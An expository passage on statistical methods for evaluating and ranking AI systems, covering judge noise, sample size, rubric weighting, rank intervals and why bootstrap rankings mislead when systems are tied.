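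The SD of 1 assumed for planning was probably too high. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, the judge from outside the panel, scored Qwen and Gemini, the gap was 0.04 points with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.09. If that interval treats the cycles as independent, it implies an SD of about 0.4 and a minimum detectable effect of 0.07. This is a rough estimate from one judge and one pair of systems. The lower SD would cut the required number of cases by 84%, but detecting even the widest of the three gaps would still take nearly seven times as many cases as the study had.

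These numbers are also correct only if the observed gaps are the true ones. With an SD of 0.4, an observed lead of 0.009 is compatible with anything from a true lead of about 0.06 to a true deficit of about 0.04. A true lead near the top of that range would be much easier to detect than it appears from the table.

### New cases and repeated calls

ValueBlindBench made five judge calls for each rationale. Someone who counted each call as a separate case would have 1,250 cases per system instead of 250, and the minimum detectable effect would appear to fall from 0.18 to 0.08. Chang and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the decision cycle as the unit. The uncertainty in an average gap has two parts:

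variance of the average gap = (variance of the true gap between cases + noise variance ÷ repeats) ÷ cases

One system may be better in calm markets and the other in volatile ones. Scoring the same rationales again reduces only the noise in the judge's scores, because it doesn't show how the systems would handle other markets. Adding new cases reduces both that noise and the uncertainty caused by differences between markets.

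In a 198-question example from Miller, having each model answer every question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 6.6. Asking four times as many questions, once each, would lower it to the same level.

Miller's repeats are new answers from the systems, which remove more noise than rescoring the same answer, because rescoring removes only the judge's own inconsistency. In ValueBlindBench, Claude's three scores for each rationale were nearly identical, so averaging them could remove very little noise.

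Repeats are more useful when systems or judges are erratic. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, in paired comparisons, sampling answers usually adds more noise than choosing questions, so averaging several answers can raise statistical power considerably. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small, older judges score the same responses 50 times. Their inconsistency accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores, and the study warns against treating a single 9 as better than a single 8.

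New cases also help less if they resemble the old ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran AI coding models 13 times on each of 36 tasks. Because results on the same task were similar, the 468 comparisons per model provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome. The study concludes that adding tasks would help, unlike adding repeats.

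ValueBlindBench has a similar weakness, because its 250 cycles come from only five market regimes, with 50 from each. If the gaps between two systems had a correlation of just 0.02 within a regime, the 250 cycles would give about as much information as 126 independent ones. An evaluator extending the study should therefore add new regimes before adding cycles to the old ones.

Adding test cases or repeats doesn't help when judges disagree about which system is better. In Anand's data, even with unlimited test cases, a single judge could not resolve differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale if the result was to hold for other judges too. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, so a better panel could probably resolve smaller differences.

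Having judges compare two outputs directly nearly removed this kind of disagreement in Anand's study. But in these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its output first, so judges need to see each pair in both orders.

### Ties at the top

ValueBlindBench had a clear leader and a tie below it, but on SWE-bench Verified even the top submissions are hard to separate. That benchmark has 500 real software problems for AI agents to fix, and automated tests rather than judges decide whether a fix works. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten submissions in pairs, giving equal weight to each of the 12 code repositories that the problems came from. Only 5 of the 45 pairs had a stable order. The order of one more pair depended on the weighting, and Huang labels the other 39 "underpowered".

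That label applies when the interval around a gap includes zero or when the gap is below 2 percentage points, the margin Huang chose. Testing on more problems might settle the first kind of pair but not the second. After correcting for comparing all 45 pairs at once, Huang could not resolve any of them.

Two of the leading submissions solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems, a difference of two problems. If their results differed on 10% of the problems, a test with 500 problems could reliably detect a gap of about 4 percentage points, and detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take about 49,000 problems.

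Other leaderboards in Huang's study were less crowded. In DataAgentBench, 10 of 28 pairs were underpowered. In Open Agent, all 66 pairs among the top 12 were stable, but Open Agent publishes only aggregate results, so Huang couldn't calculate the uncertainty from individual tasks. Systems tie when the gaps between their scores are small compared with the noise, which can happen anywhere in a ranking.

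The best systems may also be harder for judges to score. *Autorubric* used two judges to check reports from three AI research systems, and it gives the judges' agreement for each system.

| System | Position | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 1 | 75.4% | 0.398 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 2 | 77.2% | 0.497 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 3 | 82.9% | 0.654 |

The judges agreed most on the weakest system, probably because both detected the same obvious omissions. Raw agreement follows the same order, so the pattern doesn't come only from the correction for chance. Gemini's lead over OpenAI was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

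However, the judges were no better at identifying the weakest system on a given question. They agreed on the best of the three for 57% of questions and on the worst for 52%. This comparison shows that the top of a ranking can be the hardest part to judge, but three systems are too few to show that it usually is.

### When the gap is too small to matter

Scoring 96,900 cases for each of four systems, with five judge calls per case, would take about 1.9 million calls, whereas ValueBlindBench used 5,000 for its ordinary rationales. Few readers would choose a trading system for an advantage of 0.009 points on a five-point scale, so the money would be better spent on other questions.

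An evaluator can avoid this by first declaring the smallest gap that matters, then choosing enough cases to detect it. If that gap is 0.1 points, detecting it takes about 785 cases when the SD is 1, or about 126 when the SD is 0.4.

A margin also lets the evaluator distinguish practical equality from an inconclusive result. With an SD of 0.4, the interval around the 0.009 gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.06. All of it lies within a margin of 0.1, so the evaluator could call GPT-5.5 and Gemini practically equal on this rubric with these judges. With an SD of 1, the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.13, so either system could be ahead by more than the margin, and the two would share a rank interval only because the study was too small.

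## Combining dimensions into one score

The aggregate score in ValueBlindBench is the average of six dimension scores, so a change on one dimension moves it by a sixth as much. If a differently worded anchor raised one system's average for constraint awareness by 0.17 points relative to another's, the gap between their aggregates would change by 0.17/6, or 0.028 points. The widest gap among the three lower-ranked systems was 0.027, so a shift of that size could reverse the order of any two of them. Erasing a half-point lead would take a relative shift of 3 points on a five-point scale.

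When Chang and colleagues rewrote the anchor for constraint awareness, the average score on that dimension fell by 0.42 points. If every system had lost the same 0.42 points, every aggregate score would have fallen by 0.07 and the aggregate ranking would have stayed the same. But the ranking on that dimension changed, so some systems lost more than others. The differences may have been large enough to change the aggregate ranking too.

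An aggregate score can hide a large difference on one dimension. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the judge from outside the panel, scored Qwen 0.45 points above Gemini on constraint awareness but only 0.04 above it overall. The overall score averages six dimensions, so a 0.45 lead on one adds only 0.075 to the overall lead. Gemini must have led by an average of about 0.04 on the other five dimensions, which reduced Qwen's overall lead by about 0.035.

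The order of the two systems therefore depends on how much constraint awareness counts. If its weight is w and the other five dimensions share the rest equally, then

Qwen's lead = 0.45w − 0.042(1 − w)

Qwen's combined score is higher than Gemini's when constraint awareness has a weight above about 9%. Equal weighting gives that dimension 17%, which puts Qwen ahead. Leaving it out puts Gemini ahead by about 0.04.

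Qwen may really be better at respecting limits and Gemini slightly better at most other things. If so, calling them tied would omit a difference that a cautious investor would want to know about. But DeepSeek used the original, vague anchor, so the 0.45 could also come from how it interpreted "considers constraints", and the aggregate looks like a tie in either case.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

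With equal weights, a point lost on constraint awareness lowers the combined score exactly as much as a point lost on information use, so equal weighting is also a judgment about how much each dimension matters. Chang and colleagues list equal weighting among their study's limitations and leave a weighting policy to future work.

Equal weights don't give dimensions equal influence, either. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who averages three scores for each member of staff: publications, teaching and administration. The scores are unrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for seven-ninths of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for one-ninth each. (The paper prints 1/63 for each of these two, which must be a slip, since the three shares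 have to add up to 1.)

Putting the scores on the same scale doesn't fully solve the problem. If all three have the same variance but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each of those two shares 66% of its variance with the average, while publications share only 23%. Something similar can happen in the trading rubric, where judges may penalize one oversized position under three dimensions. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university league tables, and found that the declared weights hardly ever matched the actual influence.

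*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula that corrects for correlations between components, so that each has the influence its weight implies. However, the formula can produce negative weights, so a better score on one dimension could lower a system's aggregate score, which few readers would accept in a ranking.

Vague wording can also change a criterion's influence on the combined score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for outputs that satisfy it minus the average for outputs that don't. Gains differ partly because the judge scores more ambiguous criteria less decisively.

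Suppose three criteria have gains of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. An output that satisfies only the third gets a higher total (0.9) than one that satisfies only the first two (0.6). Subtracting one total from the other removes any amount that the judge gives to every output, but it doesn't correct for unequal gains.

Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B as the judge, using the correct labels to calculate the gains, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This happened partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Stretching a dimension with poor agreement to match the spread of the others could make a ranking worse in the same way.

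### When the rubric declares no weights

ValueBlindBench at least stated its weights. Many rubrics list several criteria without explaining how to score an output that is better on some and worse on others. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question about getting to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free, while Answer B recommends one option in a few words.

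| Criterion | A | B | A minus B | Weights that favor A | Weights that favor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers more than one way to travel | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says something about price | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Commits to a single recommendation | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within a 12-word limit | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Weighted difference | | | | +0.40 | −0.40 |

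A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the other. The rubric allows both sets, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes the scores.

Pan and colleagues turn this into a general rule. The evaluator first states which weights are permitted, then calculates the smallest and largest weighted difference that any of them can produce:

- If both are positive, A wins.
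- If both are negative, B wins.
- Otherwise, the rubric supports no winner.

Here the smallest and largest differences are −0.40 and +0.40, so there is no winner. If the evaluator had declared that the first two criteria must together carry at least 60% of the weight, the smallest difference would be 0.60 − 0.40, or +0.20, and A would win under every permitted weighting. Anyone who disagreed with that result could see that it depends on the 60% minimum and dispute it.

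An undecided comparison is easy to mistake for equality. With equal weights, A and B both score 0.50. So would two answers that each named two options, mentioned the cost and failed the other two criteria. Those two answers would be level under any weights at all, whereas A and B separate as soon as the weights tilt toward what one of them does well. A leaderboard that reports "tie" for both cases loses that distinction. (Even equality on every criterion doesn't show that a reader would be indifferent, since the rubric may omit something the reader cares about.)

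The rule also treats the scores as exact. In the invented ranking of travel assistants, Birch led Cedar by 0.03 points on clarity and tied with it on constraint awareness. Birch is ahead under every weighting that gives clarity any weight, so the rule would name it the winner, even though the gap is tiny and the judges interpreted constraint awareness in opposite ways. A ranking that passes the test for weights still needs the other checks.

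### Judges that choose a winner anyway

When an evaluator asks a judge which response is better overall, the judge has to weigh the criteria itself. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges decline to pick a winner when the rules don't support one. It uses simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger, and five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. A program determines exactly which criteria each response passes. In one pair, both responses correctly answer 66, but one is too long and the other leaves out a required fact.

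The test has 4,200 pairs of responses. In 2,566 of them, one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which is called dominance. In 289, the responses tie on every criterion. The other 1,345 are conflicts, where each response is better than the other on at least one criterion.

In the main version of the test, the judges saw only a list of which response was ahead on each criterion, not the responses themselves. An explicit rule required them to choose a winner only in cases of dominance and to label every conflict "underdetermined". The prompt forbade them to invent weights or priorities or to go by the majority of criteria. Six open-weight models took this test without step-by-step reasoning.

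| Judge | Conflicts in which it chose a winner | Conflicts in which it chose the same winner after the responses swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% |

All six models got every dominance and equality case right, so they failed only on conflicts, where the correct answer was to choose neither response. In 766 conflicts, GLM chose the response labeled A both before and after the two responses swapped labels, so those choices had little to do with the criteria. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same response after the swap, and all of them went to the response that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden this majority rule. On pass-or-fail criteria, majority rule amounts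 to equal weighting, which many evaluators use openly.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the error when the rule was explicit. Pan and colleagues turned on reasoning in three models and gave them every pattern of five comparisons, in several formats. The models chose an unsupported winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and got all 3,402 other judgments right.

Reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out, though. GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses for 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never chose a winner. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it chose one in 176 of 400 judgments, although it could have answered "underdetermined". Under this open prompt, it chose a winner 5% of the time when each response was ahead on one criterion and 96% when the split was four to one. The two prompts also asked for different output formats.

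It is reasonable to prefer a response that is better on four of five criteria, but in 119 of the 176 cases GPT-6.1-sol didn't state how it had weighed the criteria, so a reader couldn't tell that the model had supplied the weights. These tasks are artificial, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary evaluations. Regardless of how common it is, evaluators can easily avoid the problem by asking judges only for dimension scores and having a program combine them under a published rule.

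A program that combines dimension scores can't correct the scores themselves. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, a dataset in which people compare responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then give an overall preference. When they chose winners by dominance using each person's own scores, the result contradicted that person's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. The rate rose to 28.8% when they used the average of three other people's scores instead. The rule and the comparisons were the same, so the increase came entirely from differences in how people scored the three qualities.

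### Four ways to treat the dimensions

An evaluator can combine the dimensions using declared weights, publish a separate ranking for each dimension, leave out a dimension that judges scored unreliably, or name a winner only when one model dominates, meaning it scores at least as high as the others on every dimension and higher on at least one. Each of these methods produces a different result when applied to DeepSeek's scores for Qwen and Gemini.

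| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal declared weights | Qwen ahead by 0.04 |
| Separate rankings | Qwen ahead by 0.45 on constraint awareness, Gemini ahead by an average of 0.04 on the rest |
| Dominance only | No winner |
| Constraint awareness left out | Gemini ahead by 0.04 |

Each of these methods is defensible, so an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the scores can determine the winner, perhaps unintentionally.

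**Declared weights** suit a rubric that mixes essential and trivial criteria. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a response that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper's method asks a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, then turns the answers into weights. It uses only the question and the rubric, so nobody can adjust the weights to suit a particular response.

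Yang and colleagues found that their weights matched human preferences better than equal weights did. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) combined the same per-criterion judgments in different ways and found no consistent improvement. Careful weighting probably helps most when the rubric contains padding, and deleting the padding may work as well.

An evaluator can use a range of weights instead of exact ones. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare AI systems on four qualities and choose an overall winner. Dominance alone settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Allowing each quality any weight from 20% to 40% settled another 2.5%. In all of these additional cases, three qualities favored one system and the fourth favored the other, and the three always outweighed the fourth because together they carried at least 60% of the weight. The result contradicted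 the person's overall choice in 3.9% of these cases, compared with 0.9% for dominance. Because the additional decisions were less reliable, an evaluator should report them separately.

Weights matter much more on some leaderboards than on others. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) recalculated these averages with 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Even when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed 12% of the time.

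*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well 13 models use financial tools, recomputed its ranking with each of nine metrics removed one at a time. The lowest rank correlation with the published order was 0.974, which with 13 models means that only one pair swapped places. Such recalculations take almost no extra work, and they can also support a narrower claim than a full ranking. For example, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) reports that the same four models stayed at the top under every weighting tested.

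Ranking models separately on each dimension avoids the need for weights and lets readers apply their own priorities. Separate rankings would have shown the difference between Qwen and Gemini that the aggregate score hid. But they also make a poorly measured dimension look as reliable as the others, so each ranking needs its agreement figure beside it.

Some evaluators will still want one overall order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats each metric as a voter and ranks one model above another if it scores higher on most metrics. This can produce a cycle. If three metrics rank three systems Alder–Birch–Cedar, Birch–Cedar–Alder and Cedar–Alder–Birch, then Alder beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar and Cedar beats Alder, each on two of the three metrics. The paper identifies conditions that rule out such cycles. Voting also ignores the size of a lead, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.45, which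 is a serious drawback when systems are nearly level.

**Dominance** needs no weights, only the assumption that every dimension matters, but it often leaves systems unranked. If two systems are equally likely to lead on each of six unrelated dimensions, one of them will lead on all six only about 3% of the time. Dominance settled a far larger share of comparisons in HUMAINE, probably because people who prefer a system overall tend to score it higher on everything.

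**Leaving out a dimension** that judges disagree about a lot, such as constraint awareness, changes what the score measures. A ranking of trading systems that ignores constraint awareness may be worse than one that measures it badly. Removing a dimension can also greatly change the order, even when the dimension looks redundant. Two of the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard rank models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, but when Sha and Zhao removed one of them, the leader fell to fourth. They found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

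Chang and colleagues avoided some of this danger. Of their 36 planned comparisons, 20 showed statistically significant differences, including three on constraint awareness. They downgraded those three to tentative but still counted them when correcting for multiple comparisons, because dropping them after seeing the data would have made the remaining results look stronger than they were. However, constraint awareness still makes up a sixth of the aggregate score, so it affects the main ranking even though it was too unreliable to support a main finding by itself.

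A rule written before scoring could have dealt with this, such as "we exclude any dimension with a kappa below 0.4 from the aggregate, and publish the ranking with and without it". An evaluator who has already seen the scores can still publish both rankings and decline to order any two systems whose order differs between the rankings.

None of these methods suits a requirement that a system must meet regardless of its other strengths. Averaging lets clear prose make up for a breach of the leverage cap, and adjusting the weights only changes how clear the prose must be. If the portfolio's owner would never accept a breach, the evaluator should rank only systems that comply.

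## Working out which ranks the data support

A rank interval shows which ranks a system could hold, given the data. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate these intervals from tests between pairs of systems, using a method by the statistician Sture Holm. The evaluator needs scores for every system on the same cases.

### From pairwise tests to positions

1. **Test every pair.** For two systems, subtract one score from the other on each case and average the differences. Divide that average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of cases. A paired t-test turns the result into two p-values, one for the claim that the first system is better and one for the claim that the second is.
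2. **Correct for the number of tests.** Take one system and collect the p-values for the claims that each of the others is better than it. Holm's procedure sorts them from smallest to largest. With three p-values and an error rate of 2.5%, it compares the smallest with 0.025/3, the next with 0.025/2 and the last with 0.025, and stops at the first one that is too large. Then do the same for the claims that the others are worse. Allowing 2.5% in each direction gives a total error rate of 5%.
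3. **Count.** The system's best possible position is 1 plus the number of systems significantly better than it. Its worst possible position is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse.

Suppose four invented systems, Elm, Fir, Oak and Yew, have average scores of 4.60, 4.30, 4.20 and 4.10, and the difference between any two averages has a standard error of 0.06. About 250 cases would give that standard error if the score differences on individual cases had a standard deviation of 1.

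Elm is ahead of Fir by 0.30 points, or five standard errors, so Elm is clearly better. Fir is ahead of Yew by 0.20, or 3.3 standard errors, and the p-value of 0.0004 is well below the first threshold of 0.0083. Fir is ahead of Oak by only 0.10, or 1.7 standard errors, and the p-value of 0.048 is above the second threshold of 0.0125. One system is therefore significantly better than Fir and one is significantly worse, so Fir's rank is between 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3.

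| System | Average | Significantly better systems | Significantly worse systems | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 4.60 | none | Fir, Oak, Yew | 1 |
| Fir | 4.30 | Elm | Yew | 2 to 3 |
| Oak | 4.20 | Elm | none | 2 to 4 |
| Yew | 4.10 | Elm, Fir | none | 3 to 4 |

Many leaderboards print an error bar for each system's score instead, and readers check whether the bars overlap. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that ranks inferred this way are generally invalid, because a rank depends on the differences between systems' scores, not on the level of any one score. Suppose each average in the example has a standard error of 0.10, and the systems' scores are strongly correlated because all four tend to score low on the same cases. The standard error of the difference between two averages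 can then be as low as 0.06. Elm's 95% interval would run from 4.40 to 4.80 and Fir's from 4.10 to 4.50. These intervals overlap, even though Elm's lead of 0.30 is five times the standard error of the difference.

The correction in step 2 controls the error for one system at a time. It suits a reader who chose to look at Fir before seeing the results. Someone who picks out the winner after seeing the table needs intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. To get them, the evaluator puts the p-values for all 12 one-sided claims into a single Holm procedure at 5%, which lowers the first threshold to 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The intervals in this example stay the same, but in other evaluations they often get wider. A published ranking needs this stricter version because readers nearly always choose what to look at after seeing the ranking.

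### Ties that overlap

The data separate Fir from Yew, but not Fir from Oak or Oak from Yew. This is possible because "tied" here means that the evidence doesn't support an order, not that the true scores are equal, and two gaps that are each too small to detect can add up to a detectable one. The example therefore has two overlapping tie-classes, Fir with Oak and Oak with Yew.

The same thing happens on real leaderboards. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models on Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and choose the better one. OpenAI's o3 was second on points, with an interval of 2 to 7. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth (2 to 8), and Gemini 2.5 Flash was eighth (4 to 8). These intervals imply that o3 was significantly better than Flash, but that the data couldn't separate the preview version from either. Arena publishes its own "rank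 spread" for each model. The corrected intervals matched Arena's spreads for about half of the models and were mostly wider for the rest. For Gemma 3 27B, for example, Arena's spread was 14–24 and the corrected interval was 11–24.

Evaluators have several ways to display overlapping ties, and they don't all preserve the same information.

| System | Letters | Cluster | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | a | 1 | 1 |
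| Fir | b | 2 | 2 |
| Oak | b, c | 2 | 2 |
| Yew | c | 2 | 3 |

**Letter groups** are common in reports of crop trials and other experiments. Two systems share a letter if the data can't separate them. Oak has both b and c because it ties with Fir and with Yew, which don't tie with each other. The letters show the result of every comparison, but they become hard to read when dozens of systems overlap.

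**Clusters** are standard in machine-translation evaluation. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) uses a strict definition, in which every system in a cluster is significantly better than every system below that cluster. In the example, the evaluator can draw a line only under Elm. Fir isn't significantly better than Oak, and Oak isn't significantly better than Yew, so all three share a cluster. The table then no longer shows that Fir beat Yew.

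That loss is often acceptable, because a line between clusters is easy to interpret and the data support every comparison across it. *Beyond Human-Only* compared several ways of producing reference translations. It named two overall winners because both were in the top cluster for both language pairs, although one was only third by average score on Chinese–English. Some machine-translation competitions print rank ranges beside the clusters, which restores some of the lost detail.

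**Tiers** support much weaker claims than clusters, though the two look similar. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) places a system in tier 3 if a chain of two significant wins leads down to it, such as Elm over Fir and Fir over Yew. This guarantees that Yew's true position is third or worse, but not that Yew is worse than everything in tier 2. In the example, the data can't separate Yew from Oak. The first tier also includes any system that no other system has significantly beaten, perhaps because it has little data. The paper states these limits, but a reader who sees three tiers on a leaderboard will probably assume that the second is better than the third.

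A **partial order** lists only the comparisons that the data support. In the example, Elm beats the other three and Fir beats Yew. Three of the 24 ways to order the four systems fit these comparisons. Avelar Menendez and colleagues recommend partial orders because they let someone act on a clear advantage without breaking the remaining ties arbitrarily. In their data from Arena, the intervals for two models were narrow for short prompts and widened as prompts got longer, until the data no longer supported an order among several of the five models. An evaluator could therefore recommend one model for short prompts and decline to choose for long ones.

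Rank intervals fit in one column, which makes them the most practical choice for a long table. However, they can mislead readers who treat overlapping intervals as ties. Fir's interval is 2 to 3 and Yew's is 3 to 4, yet Fir is significantly better than Yew. A short list of the significant comparisons prevents this mistake.

ValueBlindBench is a simpler case. The three lower-ranked systems all belong to one tie-class, so each has a rank interval of 2 to 4.

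### Why resampling the ranking misleads

Many evaluators use the bootstrap to find out how stable a ranking is. They draw cases at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, rank the systems again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The range of the middle 95% of a system's positions is its rank interval. The method is easy to program and works for almost any score, but it fails when several systems are tied.

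Suppose ten systems are equally good. One of them has to finish last, and its score will typically be about 1.5 standard errors below the average of the ten. Each bootstrap resample is drawn from the observed scores, so the last-place system starts out behind. It would overtake all nine others in only about one resample in 1,000. The bootstrap interval for its rank would therefore exclude first place, even though the system is as good as the one that came first.

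Neuhof and Benjamini measured the problem in simulations with 10 or 30 systems whose true scores they knew. With ties, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 66% of the time on average, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. Without ties, the figures were 98% and almost 100%. In runs with ties and uncorrelated systems, 95% bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 71% to 77% of the time with 10 systems, but only about 57% of the time with 30. With 30 systems, giving each one 200 scores instead of 10 made almost no difference, because more data shrinks the accidental gaps between tied systems and the variation between resamples equally.

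The failure is partly due to a strict definition of tied ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini treat ten tied systems as sharing every position from first to tenth, and they count an interval as correct only if it includes all ten positions. Khosravi and Huo rank all ten systems first, so an interval only has to include first place. The bootstrap interval for the unlucky system fails under either definition.

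A true gap of a few thousandths of a point behaves almost like a tie if the standard error is ten times larger. Judged rankings have many such gaps, though exact ties are rare in practice.

The pairwise method gives wider intervals than the bootstrap. In the noisiest simulation with 30 untied, uncorrelated systems and 10 scores each, its average interval covered about half the table, compared with a fifth for the bootstrap. With 200 scores each, the averages fell to 9% of the table for the pairwise method and 5% for the bootstrap. An evaluator with few cases may therefore get very wide intervals for systems that the bootstrap would have placed correctly.

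### First in 1,000 of 1,000 resamples

Chang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first in all 1,000 of their bootstrap resamples. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the resamples were repeats. They resampled only five market regimes, which allow 126 distinct combinations.

If Claude had the highest average in each of the five regimes, it would also have the highest average in every bootstrap resample of them. A count of 1,000 out of 1,000 would then contain no more information than "five out of five", and drawing a million resamples would not add any. Suppose that Claude and one rival were equally good and the other two systems were far behind. One of the two would lead in all five regimes by luck with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or one in 16, so a tie for first place could produce a perfect bootstrap result about 6% of the time.

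The resamples don't quite show that Claude led in all five regimes, either. A resample that picks the same particular regime all five times occurs on average once in 3,125 resamples, so 1,000 resamples could easily miss a regime in which Claude was narrowly behind.

Confidence intervals from resampling five regimes tend to be too narrow, because the bootstrap slightly understates the variation between regimes and doesn't account for how poorly five values measure it. If the gap between two systems were normally distributed across regimes, a bootstrap interval labelled 95% would contain the true average gap only about 85% of the time.

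None of this makes Claude's first place doubtful. Its lead may be large and consistent enough that any reasonable test would confirm it. But the size of the lead in each regime would be much better evidence than the number of resamples, and reporting it would take only five numbers per rival.

### What counts as one observation

Resampling regimes was at least cautious. Chang and colleagues name the decision cycle as their unit of inference, but they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole regimes, which treats the regime as the unit. Whether two systems are tied can depend on which unit is used. Suppose one system leads another by 0.10 points over 250 cycles, with leads of 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.00 and −0.05 in the five regimes.

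| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation of the gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 250 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 4.0 | 1.97 |
| Regime | 5 | 0.13 | 0.057 | 1.8 | 2.78 |

The average gap is the same in both rows, but the lead is highly significant with cycles as units and not significant with regimes as units. Both calculations are correct. The first row tests whether the lead would hold in new cycles from these five regimes, and the second tests whether it would hold in new regimes, which is what someone choosing a trading system for next year needs to know.

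Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found the same effect in real data. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with results for 15 models. Each question appeared in 100 differently worded prompts. They took 100 questions from each subject, which gave 570,000 answers per model, and calculated rank intervals in three ways:

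- **Single answers as units.** Every model had a position to itself.
- **Prompt wordings as units**, with each model's score averaged over all questions. The positions were again clearly separate.
- **Subjects as units**, with each model's score averaged over all questions and wordings in a subject. Many intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth.

Having fewer subjects than wordings could by itself have widened the intervals, so Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the second analysis with only 57 of the wordings. The positions stayed separate. The overlap therefore came from how much the models' relative performance changed from subject to subject.

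The first analysis treats 100 wordings of one question as 100 independent questions, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about anything beyond this exact set of questions. The analysis by subject treats the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider population, although nobody drew them at random. That analysis is still closer to what readers want from a test of general knowledge.

With so few units, the choice of test can also matter. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the calculations with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the order of the differences more than their exact size. The rank intervals stayed the same for single answers and wordings but changed for subjects. An evaluator with five or ten units should choose the test before seeing the scores.

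Some subjects contribute almost nothing to the ranking. In virology, the models were nearly equivalent, and in 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. An evaluator can remove such subjects and rank the models on the rest, but the filtering must count toward the permitted error. Neuhof and Benjamini permitted 5% error and allotted 30% of it to the filter and 70% to the final ranking. But the new ranking covers only subjects on which the models differ, so a model that clearly leads it may be no better than the others on half of the original test.

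### Position on a new task

A model that is best on average can still do badly on the next task, so Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a prediction interval for a model's rank on a new task. They find the model's rank interval on each existing task, then discard the most extreme bounds at each end. Adding tasks narrows the interval for an average, but it doesn't necessarily narrow a prediction interval, because the model's true rank may vary from task to task.

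They tried this on TabArena, which compares methods for predicting from tables of data. By overall score, one version of the nearest-neighbor method placed above five other models. The prediction intervals put every version of that method at the bottom, because those versions had consistently ranked among the worst on individual datasets. On MMLU, the researchers set aside 10 subjects and built intervals from the other 47. They chose settings that guaranteed only 45% coverage, since a stronger guarantee would have produced much wider intervals.

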